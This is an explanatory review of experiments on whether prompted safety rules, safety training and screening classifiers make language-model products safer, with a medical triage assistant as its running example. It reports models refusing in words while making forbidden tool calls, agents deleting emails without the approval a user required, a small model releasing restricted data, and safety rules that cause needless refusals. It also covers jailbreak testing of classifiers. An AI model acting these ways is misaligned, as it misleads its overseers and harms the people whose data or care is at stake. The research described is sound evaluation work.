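To test whether a safety rule in a prompt makes a product safer, researchers usually give a model the same tasks under different prompts and compare the outputs. In most of these experiments, a safety rule reduced violations on average, sometimes by half or more. But some models refused a request in words while carrying it out, some rules lost much of their effect later in a conversation, and one policy made one model's violations more frequent.

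### How a rule changes the output

*The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically how a rule in the prompt changes what a model generates after it. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each token, a layer holds a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, which depends on all the text so far. The layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, *W*, learned in training.

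Suppose that at the end of a patient's message the vector is *a* without the safety rule and *b* with it, so the rule has changed it by *d* = *b* − *a*. The layer now computes *Wb* instead of *Wa*. The result is the same as if the rule were absent and the weights were different:

*Wb* = (*WS*)*a*, where *S* = *I* + *d a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The equation holds because *a*ᵀ*a* = ‖*a*‖², so *Sa* = *a* + *d* = *b*. Dherin and colleagues call *S* the safety operator. For an example with two numbers instead of thousands, let *a* = (2, 0) and *b* = (2.2, 0.1). Then *S* has the rows (1.1, 0) and (0.05, 1), and multiplying *S* by *a* gives *b*.

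The operator stretches vectors in the direction of *d* by a factor λ = (*a*·*b*) / ‖*a*‖², which is 1.1 in the example. If the rule leaves the vector unchanged, λ is 1. Dherin and colleagues measure how strongly the rule acts by how far λ is from 1. λ would also be 1 if the rule moved the vector at right angles to *a*, but they report that *a* and *b* point in nearly the same direction in practice.

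Both vectors depend on the patient's message, so the same rule is equivalent to a different weight change for each message. The triage assistant's rule about emergencies might have a large effect on a message about crushing chest pain and almost none on the one about the grey and clammy father. The equation has no term that compares the finished answer with the rule. It also holds for any other text in the prompt, such as a recipe, so it does not explain why a safety rule leads to safer answers.

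Dherin and colleagues measured the effect of one such rule on Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model. The rule, a single sentence, asked the model to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. Adding it reduced the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 26.5 to 13.8 per cent, but increased the share of harmless requests it refused from 11.6 to 19.6 per cent.

Whether the rule is worth adding depends on how many requests are harmful. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the rule would prevent about 13 harmful answers at these rates and add about 790 refusals of harmless requests. Ordinary messages would probably cause fewer refusals than the harmless requests in the test, which were paired with harmful ones. An integrator still has to count both kinds of error, because a triage assistant that refuses to discuss a patient's overdose could do as much harm as one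 that gives bad advice.

Dherin and colleagues then had a computer search for instructions that raise λ on harmful requests and keep it near 1 on harmless ones. When the search gave little weight to the harmless requests, compliance with harmful ones fell below 2 per cent, but the model refused more than half of the harmless ones. With a better balance, the search improved on the original sentence by about 4 percentage points on both measures, but the resulting instruction was a set of numbers that nobody can read as text. The best result with roughly readable words reduced harmful answers by 3 points and had no clear effect on refusals. The search requires access to the vectors inside the model, so an integrator that rents its model cannot run it and can only reword the rule and test again.

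### A rule against directing treatment

Breaking a rule is not always more dangerous than following it. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether instructions could keep a model within the FDA's criteria for software that is not a medical device. Such software may give clinicians general recommendations but not specific directives about diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

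They gave these limits to the versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 available in May 2024. They then asked for advice on preventive care, and after that on an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They ran each model through five scenarios, five times each. All the final answers on preventive care stayed within the limits. In the emergencies, GPT-4 went beyond them in all 25 answers and Llama 3 in 13 of 25. A further request, designed to provoke violations, produced 20 violations from GPT-4 and 9 from Llama 3.

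Many of these violations were sensible advice, such as giving naloxone, the antidote, to someone who had overdosed on opioids. A model that followed the instruction strictly might have withheld such advice. Weissman and colleagues describe all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, but their table lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for both anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. The experiment measured whether the models stayed within a regulatory limit, so an integrator would need to assess separately whether the answers were safe.

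Weissman and colleagues did not run the scenarios without the instruction, so they could not measure its effect. In 4 of the preventive-care runs, Llama 3 began to give device-like advice, but an apology then replaced it. A separate filter in the chat service seems to have done this, so even the perfect result on preventive care may not be due to the prompt alone.

Both models are now old. The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025), argues that the results suggest such models need regulation if they enter formal clinical use. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) later also found that hostile text could defeat prompted rules in most of the models it tested in simulated emergency care.

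### The same wording in different models

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) included the comparison that Weissman and colleagues lacked. It studied *tool calls*, which are outputs in a fixed format that other software carries out, such as a query to a patient database. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in simulated jobs in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. For each job they wrote seven requests, five with adversarial wording and two with plain wording, none of which should lead to a forbidden tool call.

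Every request was run with each of three system prompts. The neutral prompt described the job and the tools. The safety prompt added instructions to check whether an action was authorised, not to access sensitive personal data without permission, and to explain a refusal instead of calling the tool. The tool-encouraging prompt instead added an instruction to always call the relevant tools first. The table gives the percentage of runs without a forbidden call, from about 750 runs for each combination.

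| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The safety prompt helped every model, and the improvements are too large to be due to chance. But they ranged from 15 percentage points for Claude to 42 for GPT-5.2, so an integrator cannot assume that a rule that worked well with one model will work as well with another. Instructions unrelated to safety can also make a product less safe. The tool-encouraging prompt, which is the sort of text a developer might write to get more complete answers, increased forbidden calls in five of the six models.

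Some runs appeared safe because the model called no tools and so could not make a forbidden call. With the neutral prompt, this happened in 74 per cent of Claude's runs. Among runs with at least one call, between 11 and 24 per cent were safe, depending on the model, so Claude's large advantage mostly disappeared. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar explanation, since the tool-encouraging prompt led it, for unknown reasons, to make fewer calls of every kind. Avoiding the database may be fine when the request is improper, but a triage assistant that avoids its tools might fail to alert the nurse.

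Cartagena and Teixeira also ran legitimate requests to check whether their scoring wrongly flagged permitted work. These runs do not show how much useful work the safety prompt prevented. Gemma's extra refusals suggest that an integrator would have to measure that as well.

Putting a written policy in the prompt can even increase violations. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that plan responses to computer security incidents, using 200 incidents with and without a policy in the prompt. The policy slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with changes of about 0.14 and 1.12 respectively on a statistical scale called Cohen's *h*. If a model started with violations in 10 per cent of incidents, a fall of 0.14 would bring the rate to about 6 per cent, and a rise of 1.12 would bring it to about 60 per cent. All the violations concerned actions that required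 somebody's approval.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Many safety tests check only the text that a model produces. Cartagena and Teixeira compared the text with the model's tool calls. In 219 of about 4,500 runs with the safety prompt, or roughly 5 per cent, the model refused the request in its final answer although it had made the forbidden call. In one example, the model mentioned data protection rules in its text while it queried patient records and exported a document.

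Under the safety prompt, DeepSeek made a forbidden tool call in 31 per cent of the runs in which it refused in text, and Claude did so in 1 per cent. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in text. In some other runs, GPT-5.2 replaced private details with "[REDACTED]" in its text but included the real details in the tool call.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message, after all the tool calls had finished. In some of these runs, the model may therefore have made the call and then changed course, rather than refusing and making the call at the same time. The order makes little difference to the person whose records have left the database.

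The triage assistant could fail in a similar way if it writes advice for the patient and separately sends a rating to the health service. It might tell the patient to call an ambulance but send a rating of "routine", and a tester who reads only the conversation would count that as a success. The integrator should test every output that can lead to action. It could also have ordinary code compare the text with the rating. When Cartagena and Teixeira added code that blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, but less private data reached the final text.

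### Plain language, formal logic and conditions

If models break rules because the wording is vague, more exact wording should help. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SENTINEL* with simulated household robots controlled by language models. They wrote each safety rule both in plain English and in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example, "if the oven is on, it must be turned off eventually" becomes G(ON(oven) → F(OFF(oven))), where G means "always" and F means "eventually".

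Zhan and colleagues first had the models write plans for 91 household tasks, such as cooking pasta, with no safety rules, the plain rules or the logical rules. They sampled five plans for each task and used a program to check them against the rules. They then had the models carry out 211 tasks in a second simulator with more realistic physics, making several attempts at each task with either the logical rules or no rules. The table gives the percentage of plans or attempts that were both successful and safe.

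| Model | Plans, no rules | Plans, plain rules | Plans, logical rules | Execution, no rules | Execution, logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 67.7 | 22.9 | 30.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.4 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 19.6 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 20.1 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 88.8 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

Rules improved the plans of all four models, and rules written in logical notation did slightly better than rules in plain English. With so few tasks, a difference of one or two points could be chance. For three of the four models, adding plain rules helped more than translating those rules into logic. An integrator whose experts can't read logic would probably lose little by using plain rules. Logical notation did not help the weakest models. Llama 3.1 8B produced safe and successful plans in about 1 per cent of cases with any of the prompts.

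In execution, the logical rules made all four models safer, but the gain was under 2 points for Claude and Gemini. Three models also completed fewer tasks, so their share of attempts that were both safe and successful fell. A test that counted only violations would not have shown this drop.

Many of the accidents during execution were outside the model's direct control. In 20 tasks, the robot had to carry a lit candle somewhere else without passing close to anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts was both safe and successful, partly because a separate navigation program, which never received the safety rule, chose a route past towels. Similarly, a rule in the triage assistant's prompt cannot affect a queueing system that puts an urgent case behind 30 routine ones.

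Zhan and colleagues also asked the models to translate plain rules into logic, to see whether they interpreted the rules correctly. GPT-5 correctly translated 99 per cent of rules about the order of events but only 37 per cent of rules about states that must never occur. Rules of the second kind were harder when they had a condition, such as keeping paper away from the stove when it is on. Models that translated better also tended to plan more safely, though a wrong translation does not prove that a model would break the rule, since it may have trouble only with the notation.

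*SafePyramid* (2026) found a related weakness when GPT-5.5 had to judge material against a written policy. In 54 per cent of the failures sampled for one type of rule, the model reacted to a superficial cue without checking whether the rule applied. Many medical rules have conditions that determine whether they apply. To follow the rule "Send chest pain to the emergency services unless a doctor has already assessed this episode", a model must judge whether a doctor has assessed the episode as well as whether the person has chest pain.

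Longer prompts do not reliably solve the problem. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), models had to decide which scenario in a clinical guideline matched a patient. Adding the guideline's rules to the prompt raised exact agreement with the reference answers from 38.3 to 59.5 per cent. Adding worked examples and instructions to reason step by step did not consistently raise it further. Ordinary code running the same rules reached 79.9 per cent, but it works only when the patient's details are in a structured form.

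### Rules stated much earlier

Most of these tests apply a rule soon after the model receives it, but in a long conversation the rule may matter many messages later. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The assistant does so at first. After a long exchange about other things, the user asks it to continue the clean-up, and it starts deleting emails without asking.

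Shen and colleagues built 103 scenarios of this kind, covering email, files, finance and other tasks, with no attacker or hostile text. Each scenario has a short and a long version. When the user returns to the task, they either repeat the safety rule or leave it in the earlier conversation. Shen and colleagues ran all four combinations five times per model and counted the runs in which the model finished the task but broke the rule.

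In short conversations, GPT-5.5 did this in 1.0 per cent of runs whether or not the user repeated the rule. In long conversations, the rate was still 1.0 per cent if the user repeated the rule, but 12.4 per cent if the user did not. For the other four models that Shen and colleagues tested through an API, the rate was between 8.9 and 9.7 per cent when the rule appeared only in the long history, and at most 2.9 per cent when the user repeated it. The rate for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that can run on local hardware, rose from 2.5 to 31.1 per cent.

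The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, so the rule was still in the model's input. A model that can state a rule may still break it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) found that models developing ideas over several turns could still recall constraints that their output had broken. This happened much more often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with GPT-5.4. Integrators should therefore not treat a correct answer to "What are your safety rules?" as evidence that the model will follow them.

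A model's earlier actions can make it less likely to follow a rule, even if those actions were correct. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which Qwen3.5-4B handled private data for a larger model in the cloud. After sending two email addresses that it was allowed to release, it also sent a restricted one. When the earlier questions were about room numbers instead, it refused the same request. The earlier releases may have made another release more likely, much as examples in a prompt do. Tests that start each case in a new conversation would miss this failure.

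Shen and colleagues found that repeating the relevant safety rules with each new request reduced unsafe completions. They used a language model to extract the rules from the conversation and store them. For Qwen3.5-4B, unsafe completions fell from 31.1 to 4.3 per cent with this method, but only to 28.0 per cent with a simpler reminder in the prompt. Since the triage integrator controls the text its product sends to the model, it could repeat the rule about emergencies with every message. It would still have to test the effect, because Shen and colleagues studied rules stated by users, and a model may treat a rule in the system prompt differently if its supplier has trained it to prioritise system prompts.

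Combining the repeated rules with a check in ordinary code reduced GPT-5.5's unsafe completions to zero in 515 runs. The runs were five repetitions of 103 scenarios, so the upper limit on the failure rate is between 0.6 and 2.9 per cent, depending on how much information the repetitions add. This limit applies only to scenarios like these.

Shen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a small remaining risk becomes serious over a long period of use. If the chance of breaking a rule is at least ε at every opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 per cent, that is 63 per cent after 100 opportunities, and it approaches certainty as the number grows. The conclusion depends on the risk not shrinking too fast. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved each time, the chance of any violation could never exceed 20 per cent.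 Shen and colleagues assume that the risk has a lower limit and do not measure one over repeated use. The assumption is reasonable for a product that stays the same, but an integrator that finds and corrects failures may reduce the risk over time.

### Results with newer models

Newer models follow prompted rules better in some tests. Zhan and colleagues tested both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with logical rules. The share of plans that were safe and successful was 67.7 per cent for GPT-5 and 86.9 per cent for GPT-5.5. In execution, the share rose from 30.8 to 51.7 per cent, a much larger improvement than the rules had brought to GPT-5. Zhan and colleagues did not report results for GPT-5.5 without rules, so it is unclear how much of its better performance depends on them. GPT-5.5 was still unsafe in about a third of attempts with the rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 was unsafe in 45 per cent.

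The newer models are not good at finding such violations either. When Zhan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge attempts, it correctly identified 95 per cent of the safe ones, but in nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe ones it either missed the violation or misidentified it. An integrator that relies on such a judge to compare two prompts could wrongly conclude that both are safe.

A model that performs better in general is not necessarily better at remembering rules. In Shen and colleagues' tests with long conversations, GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of safe completions when the user repeated the rule, but the highest rate of unsafe completions among the five models reached through an API when the rule was only in the history. The differences between those five in the second case could be chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models from their suppliers in these experiments,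 and both suppliers have released others since. On this evidence, newer models follow stated rules more often than older ones, but still not always.

### From an average effect to a limit on failures

Showing that a rule has an effect takes far fewer tests than showing that failures are rare. About two dozen independent runs with each prompt would usually be enough to detect a change as large as GPT-5.2's, which went from 31 to 73 per cent safe under the safety prompt. If a rule cut the triage assistant's missed emergencies from 10 to 5 per cent, the integrator would need about 435 emergencies with each prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, the integrator would need 2,995 emergencies without a miss.

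The experiments use deliberately difficult scenarios, so Claude's 95 per cent safe rate under the safety prompt does not mean that a hospital should expect violations in 5 per cent of requests. Even within Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Claude's safe rate with the neutral prompt ranged from 98 per cent in employment to 49 per cent in computer infrastructure.

An integrator can still use the method on its own product by removing one safety rule at a time from the prompt and running the same representative cases with and without it. The cases should include long conversations and every output that can lead to action. If the rule makes no measurable difference, the safety case should not rely on it to prevent the hazard. The rule might still help with cases too rare to appear in the test, so the integrator may reasonably keep it if it does not cause extra refusals.

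## Experiments on safety mechanisms built by training

The same safety prompt helped some models far more than others, presumably in part because their suppliers had trained them differently. Suppliers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's text, and to refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely. They also train separate classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Published experiments have tested all of these methods, but mostly on attempts at misuse and hardly ever on hazards like a missed heart attack.

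### Training a model to rank its instructions

The text a model receives contains markers that separate the system prompt from the user's message, but the model gives the system prompt priority only as far as its training has taught it to. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to follow this priority also makes it follow safety rules when the training had nothing to do with safety, in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*.

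They began with tasks in which the system prompt sets a rule that a short program can check. In one, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. For half of the 7,192 tasks, another language model rewrote the user's message to contradict the rule, in this example by asking for no special formatting. The model in training generated reasoning about how the two instructions relate, then an answer. A program checked whether the answer followed the system prompt's rule, and *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, adjusted the model's weights to make passing outputs more likely.

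Zheng and colleagues then wrote safety rules into the system prompt, including one against answering questions about dangerous subjects, and added a hint that the system prompt takes precedence. They sent the models requests from WildJailbreak, a public test set of deceptively worded harmful requests and harmless ones for comparison. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

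| Model | No safety rules | Safety rules and hint | Same prompt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90 | 73 | 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 64 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82 | 50 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 30 | 38 | 24 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 91 | 88 | 71 |

Training reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B complied with from 64 to 41 per cent, using the same prompt. The trained model still answered 98 per cent of harmless requests, so it had not simply become reluctant to answer. A copy trained only on tasks without conflicts still complied with 58 per cent of harmful requests, so much of the improvement came from training on conflicts. How well a prompt works therefore depends partly on the model's training. It is harder to tell how much the trained models depend on the prompt, because the main results do not include tests of these models without the safety rules.

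Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the newest and largest of the five, complied with more harmful requests with the rules than without them. A written security policy had a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training more than reversed the effect, but an integrator who tested only the trained model would not know that the rules had increased compliance with harmful requests before training.

Training also made one result worse. In another test, attempts to override Phi-4-mini-reasoning's system prompt succeeded 40 per cent of the time before training and 58 per cent afterwards. The model's success with legitimate requests on the same test rose from 33 to 72 per cent. The untrained model may have resisted attacks partly because it seldom followed instructions of any kind.

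Zheng and colleagues trained only on single messages, but the training also helped in longer conversations, where Qwen3-8B's score on conflicts rose from 41 to 85 per cent. This matters because rules stated early in a conversation tend to lose their effect. In a more ordinary test, based on OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, adding a policy to the prompt raised compliance more than training did. Qwen3-8B complied in 74 per cent of cases without a policy in the prompt, 87 per cent with one and 90 per cent after training as well.

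This kind of training should help the triage assistant when a patient writes "Whatever you do, don't send me to hospital", which conflicts with the rule about emergencies. It may not help at all with the patient who plays down her chest pain, because her message contains no conflicting instruction.

### Training on safe answers

A supplier can also train a model to answer safely without a rule in the prompt. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning*. The supplier collects harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, then adjusts the model's weights until it is likely to generate the paired answers.

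Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes average performance over all the examples, which can hide serious failures. Suppose a supplier wants the model to refuse harmful requests with a probability of at least 0.9. If the probability is 0.99 for 98 requests and 0.10 for the other two, the average is 0.97. The model meets the target on average but will usually comply with those two requests.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit for each example instead. Their training procedure keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe version of itself, subject to two conditions:

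*P*(refusal) ≥ *a* for every harmful request, and

*P*(refusal) ≤ *b* for every harmless request.

Each training example has a weight. The procedure raises the weight while the example violates its limit and lowers it once the example meets the limit. The two requests in the invented case would gain influence on training until the model refused them too. Because a few examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, the method can also relax individual limits, with a penalty that the developer chooses.

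Hounie and colleagues tried this on Llama-7B, an old open-weight model, with about 12,000 safety examples. The trained model refused every harmful request in a test set not used in training, and its score on a standard test of helpfulness fell by 5 per cent. With limits on the average, and with other methods, the score fell by 9 per cent for the same refusal rate. In the worst 5 per cent of test cases, the average violation was less than a third as large as with limits on the average.

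The score was not perfect on a second set of harmful requests, where a separate classifier judged 96 per cent of the answers harmless. This was still better than the alternatives, which scored between 45 and 78 per cent in the runs that Hounie and colleagues highlight. They give no mathematical bound on how well limits that hold for the training examples will hold for new requests. The evidence for new requests is a test result, as it would be for a rule in a prompt, although the word "constraint" can suggest a guarantee.

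Another experiment by Hounie and colleagues is more relevant to a triage assistant, which should not respond to a heart attack by refusing to help. They trained small models to choose between answering directly, asking a follow-up question, telling the user that a necessary tool is missing, and calling a tool. When the limits applied to the average across examples, Llama-3.2-1B became better at recognising questions it could not answer but worse at asking follow-up questions. Limits on each example gave more even results. An integrator could use the method to require a high probability of the top rating for every recorded emergency, so that good results on heart attacks could not compensate for poor ones on strokes. The computing would be affordable, since all the experiments ran on a quarter of one data-centre graphics processor.

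### Side effects of further training

Further training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and others, which found that fine-tuning on apparently harmless data could have unintended consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby worry about one such consequence, accidental damage to the supplier's protections.

More recently, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways on their harmless formatting tasks. They trained the supervised versions to imitate 60,000 outputs from a larger model. The table gives percentages, and lower is better only in the last column.

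| Training of Qwen3-8B | Conflicts resolved correctly | General knowledge | Mathematics | Successful attempts to override the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 81 | 93 | 49 |
| Supervised, all weights | 65 | 68 | 76 | 51 |
| Supervised, small set of added weights | 66 | 78 | 86 | 31 |
| By reward | 63 | 81 | 94 | 33 |
| By random reward | 41 | 78 | 91 | 61 |

Supervised training of all the weights taught the model to resolve conflicts about as well as the other methods did, but lowered its scores by 13 points in general knowledge and 18 in mathematics. An integrator who tested only the trained behaviour would have missed this loss, even though a product such as a triage assistant needs medical knowledge as much as obedience.

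The last row shows, on a small scale, that safeguards can weaken without any harmful training data. The tasks were the same, but the program gave rewards at random, so the model had nothing useful to learn. Attempts to override its system prompt, which contained the safety rules, then succeeded 61 per cent of the time instead of 49. This is one model on one test, and nobody would deliberately train a product with random rewards. But an integrator might well fine-tune a model on harmless examples to give its advice a warmer tone, and would then have to repeat all its safety tests, including those the original model had passed.

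Suppliers have more data and more experience with these side effects. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model responds more safely to unsafe requests than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and needlessly refuses fewer harmless ones. If so, a model can be made safer without refusing more harmless requests. The claim concerns OpenAI's own test requests, so the integrator still has to find out whether the new model is better or worse at recognising a stroke.

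### Classifiers that screen the conversation

Developers can train a separate classifier without changing the main model's weights. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its *Constitutional Classifiers*, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example. A language model then generates many examples of allowed and blocked content, and the developers train a classifier on them.

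In several experiments the developers set the classifier's blocking threshold so that it flagged 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. They chose this as a rate of refusals that users would tolerate, then measured how much harmful material still got through.

In the first version, one classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output. This version reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that reviews such systems. It also added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

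Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor. Its first stage is a *linear probe*, which uses the vectors that the main model computes anyway as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number in these vectors by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*·*h* + *b*.

Here *h* stands for the vectors, *w* for the learned weights and *b* for a constant. During training, the system averages the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word cannot cause a whole answer to be flagged. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, such a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs around 8 billion.

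The probe examines all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the answer together with the question, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights to decide whether to block. The table compares this system with its predecessors and defines a serious weakness as an approach that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

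| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses found by testers | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

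The clearest result is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The announcement also reports that the new system cut refusals by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older type of system refused only 0.073 per cent, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems in that comparison refused less than the final one.

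The evidence of greater robustness is also weaker than it looks. At the older system's rate of 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, testers would expect to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance, but they are not independent, because a tester usually tries many variations of one idea. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments to testers between rounds. They report that outside experts found a general way past the two-stage version that had no probe, though it took substantial effort.

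### What the error rates leave out

In its announcement, Anthropic calls 0.005 per thousand a "detection rate". This is the rate at which testers discovered serious weaknesses, not the share of harmful conversations the classifier catches. An assessor needs that share, but neither the paper nor the announcement gives it for the system in production.

A detection rate is available for a different classifier, which Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration trained to recognise conversations about nuclear weapons. In tests it identified 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations and flagged no harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic gives only one figure, 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing. If both sources describe the same test, the figures agree only if roughly three quarters of the test conversations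 were harmful. In real traffic that share is surely tiny, so the accuracy would be quite different. The absence of false alarms also means little without knowing how many harmless conversations were tested. If there were 300, the true false-alarm rate could still be 1 per cent, or nine or ten false alarms a day for the triage assistant.

Other developers vary in how usefully they report errors for an assessor. *RealGuard* (2026) describes classifiers with 1 to 8 billion parameters (weights) that need only 27 to 57 milliseconds per decision. The largest has an F1 score of 82.8 out of 100 on requests. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, so an assessor cannot work out from it how many emergencies such a classifier would miss. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports the two kinds of error separately and measures them for different kinds of input, such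 as long documents and conversations of several turns. This is better practice, because an average over all inputs can hide one kind on which the classifier fails. Like Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probes can work with a more expensive classifier. Two thresholds determine how many uncertain cases go to that classifier, so developers can trade accuracy against cost.

*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports the figures an integrator would want for its own safeguard, in this case for roadside units that exchange messages with vehicles. The designers allowed at most 3 per cent false alarms and chose a threshold of 0.42, at which the classifier wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of safe inputs and missed 2.0 per cent of unsafe ones. All the checks together took at most 118 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases, within a limit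 of 150. The error rates appear to come from the same data the designers used to choose the threshold, which would make them slightly too low.

If a classifier for the triage assistant had these error rates, it would miss one of the 50 daily emergencies and send about 26 of the other 950 patients to the nurse. The health service could then decide whether to lower the threshold, which would reduce misses but give the nurse more work.

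Suppliers' classifiers are unlikely to catch dangerously wrong advice, because suppliers screen for misuse. In a report on the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes its classifiers as blocking "a narrow class of harmful information". A reply that tells a man with a heart attack to rest and drink water contains nothing forbidden, so even the best of these classifiers would let it through.

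### Prompted rules and trained mechanisms compared

An assessor of the triage assistant would get different evidence from a rule in the prompt, the supplier's training and a classifier the integrator trained.

| What the assessor wants | Rule in the prompt | Training by the supplier | Classifier trained by the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold with measured error rates | Usually only the wording can change | The supplier sets any threshold and may not publish misses | Yes |
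| Access to weights and training data | Only the prompt is open to inspection | Weights only if the model is open; training data rarely | Yes, except for the supplier's earlier training of the base model |
| Control of versions | Full for the prompt, limited for a rented model | Little with a rented model | Full, if the integrator runs it itself |
| Independence from the main model | None within the same call | None for trained behaviour, some for a separate classifier | Potentially the most, but it needs testing |

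A prompted model can also have the advantage in the first row if its supplier reveals token probabilities. An integrator can ask the model for a rating, set a threshold on the probability of "emergency", and measure misses and false alarms at each threshold, as it would for a trained classifier. Many integrators discard these probabilities and use only the word the model generates.

Training its own classifier also leaves the integrator with fewer examples for testing. Suppose it has collected 3,000 confirmed emergencies. If it writes a prompted rule without looking at them, it can test the rule on all 3,000, and a test with no misses would support a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000. If it trains a classifier on 2,000 of them, only 1,000 remain for testing, and a test with no misses would only support a miss rate below about 1 in 330. The classifier may be better than the prompt, but the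 integrator couldn't show as low a miss rate for it.

Access to the weights and training data gives an assessor only limited help. The assessor can check whether the data includes any patients whose only symptom is jaw pain, but cannot tell from the weights what the classifier will do with the next such patient. The evidence for that is still statistical, as it is for a prompt.

The independence of safety mechanisms can partly be measured. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores their classifiers gave the same harmful conversations. Two separate classifiers, trained on the same kind of data, ranked the conversations more similarly than a classifier and the probe did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each combination on the test data itself, which makes every combination look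 somewhat better, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

The probe's larger contribution is surprising because it reads the internal vectors of the model it guards, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's objection it should have added less. The vectors probably contain information about harmful intent that the model's answer does not reflect. A probe would not help if the model had never connected jaw pain with the heart, because the vectors would then contain nothing for it to find. Only an integrator with an open-weight model can build a probe.

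A supplier's safeguards can cause an integrator the most trouble in controlling versions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. In August it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change was meant to let through questions about symptoms and laboratory results, among others.

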